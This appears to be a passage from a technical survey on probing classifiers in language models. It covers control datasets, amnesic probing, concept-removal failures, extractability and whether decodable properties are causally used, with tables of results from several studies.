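How much varied training data helps depends on the property. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. Most test sets for harmful replies, and all those for following instructions, pair each prompt with a good and a bad reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance. The table gives the median AUROC on the other kinds of conversation, first for text written by language models, then for samples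 from the existing datasets.

| Property | Model-written | Existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could harm someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Training a probe on one kind of conversation is nearly enough for it to detect high-stakes situations in the other kinds, whereas a probe for instruction-following needs examples of almost every kind of failure. But the stakes depend on the situation itself, so pairing two replies to the same prompt can't rule out a topic shortcut in the high-stakes probe. Some of its good transfer may come from vocabulary that urgent situations share. For all three properties, probes also transferred better between model-written conversations, perhaps because they had partly learned the habits of the models that wrote the conversations.

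## Does a property that passes these tests matter to the model's output?

A researcher who has ruled out shortcuts can claim that a representation encodes a property, but she still doesn't know whether the model uses it. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the representation h better than a suitable baseline can. It is easy to decode if a simple probe, or one trained on little data, can do this. The model uses the property if changing how h encodes it would change the output.

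None of the measures in the earlier sections can show that a model's output depends on a property. Suppose h consists of two numbers, one for the tense of a sentence and one for whether its subject is singular. Two networks compute this h, but the output of one depends only on the first number and the output of the other only on the second. A probe for tense is perfectly accurate on both networks, and its selectivity, codelength and usable information are the same for both, because these measures depend only on h and the labels. Giving the probe the same form as a network's next component doesn't distinguish the networks either, because the probe still learns its own weights.

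Let c stand for the part of the network that turns h into an output. A test of use has to involve c, for example by comparing

c(h) with c(h after removing or changing the property)

### A property the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help them with their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The resulting "control dataset" changes the data the network learns from, whereas a control task changes only the probe's labels. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

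They trained one set of networks on each control dataset and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed the sentence vectors with a small MLP. The words that reveal the property in the probe's training data didn't appear in its test data, so memorising them didn't help. The table shows probing accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

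| Property | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors: control data | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Random word vectors: control data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Training on control data lowered probing accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any of the networks tested, and sometimes raised it. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell sharply when the networks started from random ones. Even with random vectors, accuracy stayed above 60%, although an untrained network might have done as well.

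Probing accuracy was therefore almost the same whether or not the property could have helped with the task, so a high score is no evidence that the property did help. The control is slightly imperfect, because the automatic tense labels matched the labels of the probing data only 89% of the time. A property that is useless for the task may still affect the output. A network trained almost entirely on the past tense might well give a different answer when a sentence is put in the present tense, but Ravichander and colleagues didn't test this.

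They also created a task in which the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes could tell which strings contained a c considerably better than chance, though the c was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded the c less well but did the task about equally well, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

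### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from BERT's representations and measuring how much worse BERT becomes at predicting words. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from h.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, this gives h′ = h − (w · h)w.
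3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until the classifier is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the final vector to BERT's output layer and count how often the top prediction is still the correct word.

Removing many directions would damage any representation, so the main control removes the same number of random directions. The next table gives the scores, in percent, from applying the method to BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

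| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct: random removal | Words correct: property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
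| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them doesn't lower the model's accuracy. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers it by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by less than 5. When the researchers then gave the output layer the correct tags and retrained it, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, about as high as when they did the same without removing anything. The removal had therefore taken away little that the tags couldn't replace.

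Dependency labels show the largest drop, but this is weaker evidence that the property matters to the output. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors ruins almost any prediction, and removing as many dimensions at random accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost. Supplying the correct labels restored accuracy only to 73.8%.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance. The rank correlation across the six properties was close to zero (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The comparison also doesn't subtract the damage from random removal. Doing so raises the correlation to about 0.58, which is still not significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be decodable without the model using it.

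That result depends partly on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Phrase boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers. A null result at the last layer shows only that the output layer doesn't depend on the property, since earlier layers may already have used it.

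When the word was hidden and the 12 tags were removed, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". We would expect such errors if BERT no longer had information about which part of speech belonged in the gap.

### When removal damages something else

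The method assumes that the classifier's directions encode the property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions, when the property has its own features in h and those features alone predict it perfectly.

For example, suppose h contains one number, m, for a person's profession and another, p, for their gender. A classifier for profession uses only the sign of m, so it ignores gender. A researcher then trains a linear probe for gender. The examples hardest to classify are at m = 0.5, p = 1 for one gender and m = −0.5, p = −1 for the other. A probe that uses only p classifies both correctly, and each is at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that also uses m, with weights on m and p in the ratio 0.5 to 1, increases this distance to about 1.12.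 Common training methods favour a larger distance, so they tend to find a probe that uses both numbers.

Removing that probe's direction changes the first number to

m′ = 0.8m − 0.4p

The classifier for profession now depends on gender, although it didn't before. For someone with m = 0.5 and p = 2, m′ is −0.4, so the predicted profession changes. A researcher using amnesic probing would see accuracy fall and conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

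Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, the main task was to detect contradictions, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of that property, so the classifier had no reason to rely on it. Repeated removal should therefore have left accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell to chance unless contradiction and negation were uncorrelated in the data used for the removal. On two datasets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

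Removing random directions is a poor control for this, because random directions rarely line up with the features the main task needs, while a probe trained on correlated labels can find those features. Balancing the data can help, as it does with shortcuts, but this is hard for parts of speech and word prediction, since a word and its part of speech are correlated in any natural text. Retraining with the correct labels is a better check in that case, because the labels alone can't replace other features that the removal destroyed.

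An intervention can also strengthen a property instead of removing it. Belinkov describes a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradients to adjust how a language model represented the number of a sentence's subject. This had little effect on word prediction in general, but it improved performance on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. So probes sometimes find features that a model uses. The result also shows that such use can be missed when performance is averaged over ordinary text, because few words depend on any one property.

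### Does ease of extraction predict use?

Some evidence connects what a probe finds to the model's behaviour. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, start from a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning (further training) on MultiNLI, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. In the training data, 90% of such pairs were labelled as implication, so shared words were a good but imperfect guide.

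Lovering and colleagues suspected that models rely more on whichever feature is easier to extract. They built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each dataset has a target feature t, which always determines the label, and a spurious feature s, which usually occurs with t. In one dataset, t is agreement between subject and verb, and s is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical and leaves only s.

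The researchers started with 2,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither. They then added counterexamples that had only s, at rates from 0 to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model classified almost everything correctly. They compared this rate with

relative extractability = codelength of s / codelength of t

using the online code. A high ratio means that t is easy to extract compared with s. The rank correlation between the ratio and the rate of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed before it stopped relying on the spurious one.

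An experiment with number sequences gave a more extreme contrast. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, an LSTM needed counterexamples in only 0.1% of its data. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, which had about a thousand times the codelength of the spurious feature, the LSTM kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

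This is good evidence that ease of extraction matters, but not that a short codelength shows that the model uses a feature. Lovering and colleagues predicted which features a model would come to rely on during fine-tuning, not which ones it already relies on. They also computed the codelengths by training the whole model rather than a probe on frozen representations, so their measure describes how quickly the model learns a feature. That makes it less surprising that the measure predicts which feature the model adopts.

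The prediction and the outcome also overlap because both involve separating sentences with both features from sentences with only s. The fine-tuned model has to learn this distinction to stop relying on s. The researchers measured the target feature's codelength by training a classifier on the same distinction, because natural sentences with only the target feature were hard to generate. They note that they haven't shown the link to be causal, and suggest testing this by first training the model on a related task to make the target feature easier to extract, then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

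*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) adapts the method to fine-tuning with rewards and, according to its title, reaches a similar conclusion. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses codelength to measure how easily a probe can extract two biases, towards shared words and towards negation, from models trained to avoid them. If such training makes a bias easier to extract, as the title suggests, then a feature can have a short codelength even though the model relies on it less.

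### Probes and interventions on large language models

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe detects in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with what the model uses. They took the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues and ranked the features from a sparse autoencoder once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by their effect on the model's behaviour. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their features, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

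Removing features that the probe and the model shared flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe therefore relied on some features the model uses and many it doesn't. The probe's weights alone weren't enough to distinguish the two kinds, but adding statistics about how the features activate helped considerably. This result covers one probe on one model.

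If changing a representation along the probe's direction has no effect, either the model doesn't use the property or the probe has found the wrong direction. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, for example, moving the activations along a direction derived from the probe didn't change the model's behaviour at any strength. Replacing one sentence's whole vector with another's did change it at particular layers. The second intervention is more powerful but less specific, because it transfers every difference between the two sentences.

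*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by choosing a property that Llama-2-7B is known to use. Earlier work had found that moving the model's activations along a particular direction changes the year of birth it gives for a person. If moving them along a new probe's direction doesn't change the decade that the model predicts, the probe must be at fault. According to the paper's full title, unregularised probes favour features that fail this test. Restricting a probe can thus help to find what a model uses, for a reason unrelated to memorising labels, but checking whether the restriction worked requires an intervention.

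Probes can also do poorly in layers that matter to the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors for the image regions that contain objects affected the model's answer, although probes could barely read the count from those vectors. In the final layers, probes read the count from these regions' vectors accurately, but changing them had little effect. By then, the model had apparently copied the count to the vector from which it produces its answer. A researcher who intervened only where probes did well would have missed the middle layers.

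Researchers can check such results against a known algorithm in small models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained networks on sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the identity of that open bracket and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the network's performance, but blocking its attention to the open bracket destroyed performance. Blocking attention may be more disruptive in general than removing a few directions, which could explain part of the contrast.

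An effect larger than that of a random intervention doesn't prove that the property itself matters to the output either. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) removed features that respond to ungrammatical sentences, which raised the probability the models gave such sentences more than removing random features did. If the features encoded violations specifically, removing them should also have had little effect on grammatical sentences, but the removals rarely produced both results. The study concludes that the models contain information about violations, but not in a form that these interventions can separate from other information about the sentence.

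### Matching the measure to the aim

Belinkov doubts that probing can support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but he thinks better controls and measures do support relative claims and answers to questions such as how easy a property is to extract. He advises researchers to choose a measure that suits the aim of their study. They should measure the probe's complexity if they want to know how easy a property is to extract, and report how the probe trades accuracy against complexity if they are designing a new one. They have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses a property. He also recommends control tasks for properties of words and control datasets for properties of sentences, but he doesn't expect every study to include every check.

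Researchers who make comparative claims still have to name the measure they used, since selectivity and codelength ranked ELMo's layers differently. Belinkov advises researchers to intervene, but later work by Kumar and colleagues implies that they should run a check before interpreting a drop in performance. They should apply the same intervention to a model that doesn't use the property and confirm that its output stays the same.
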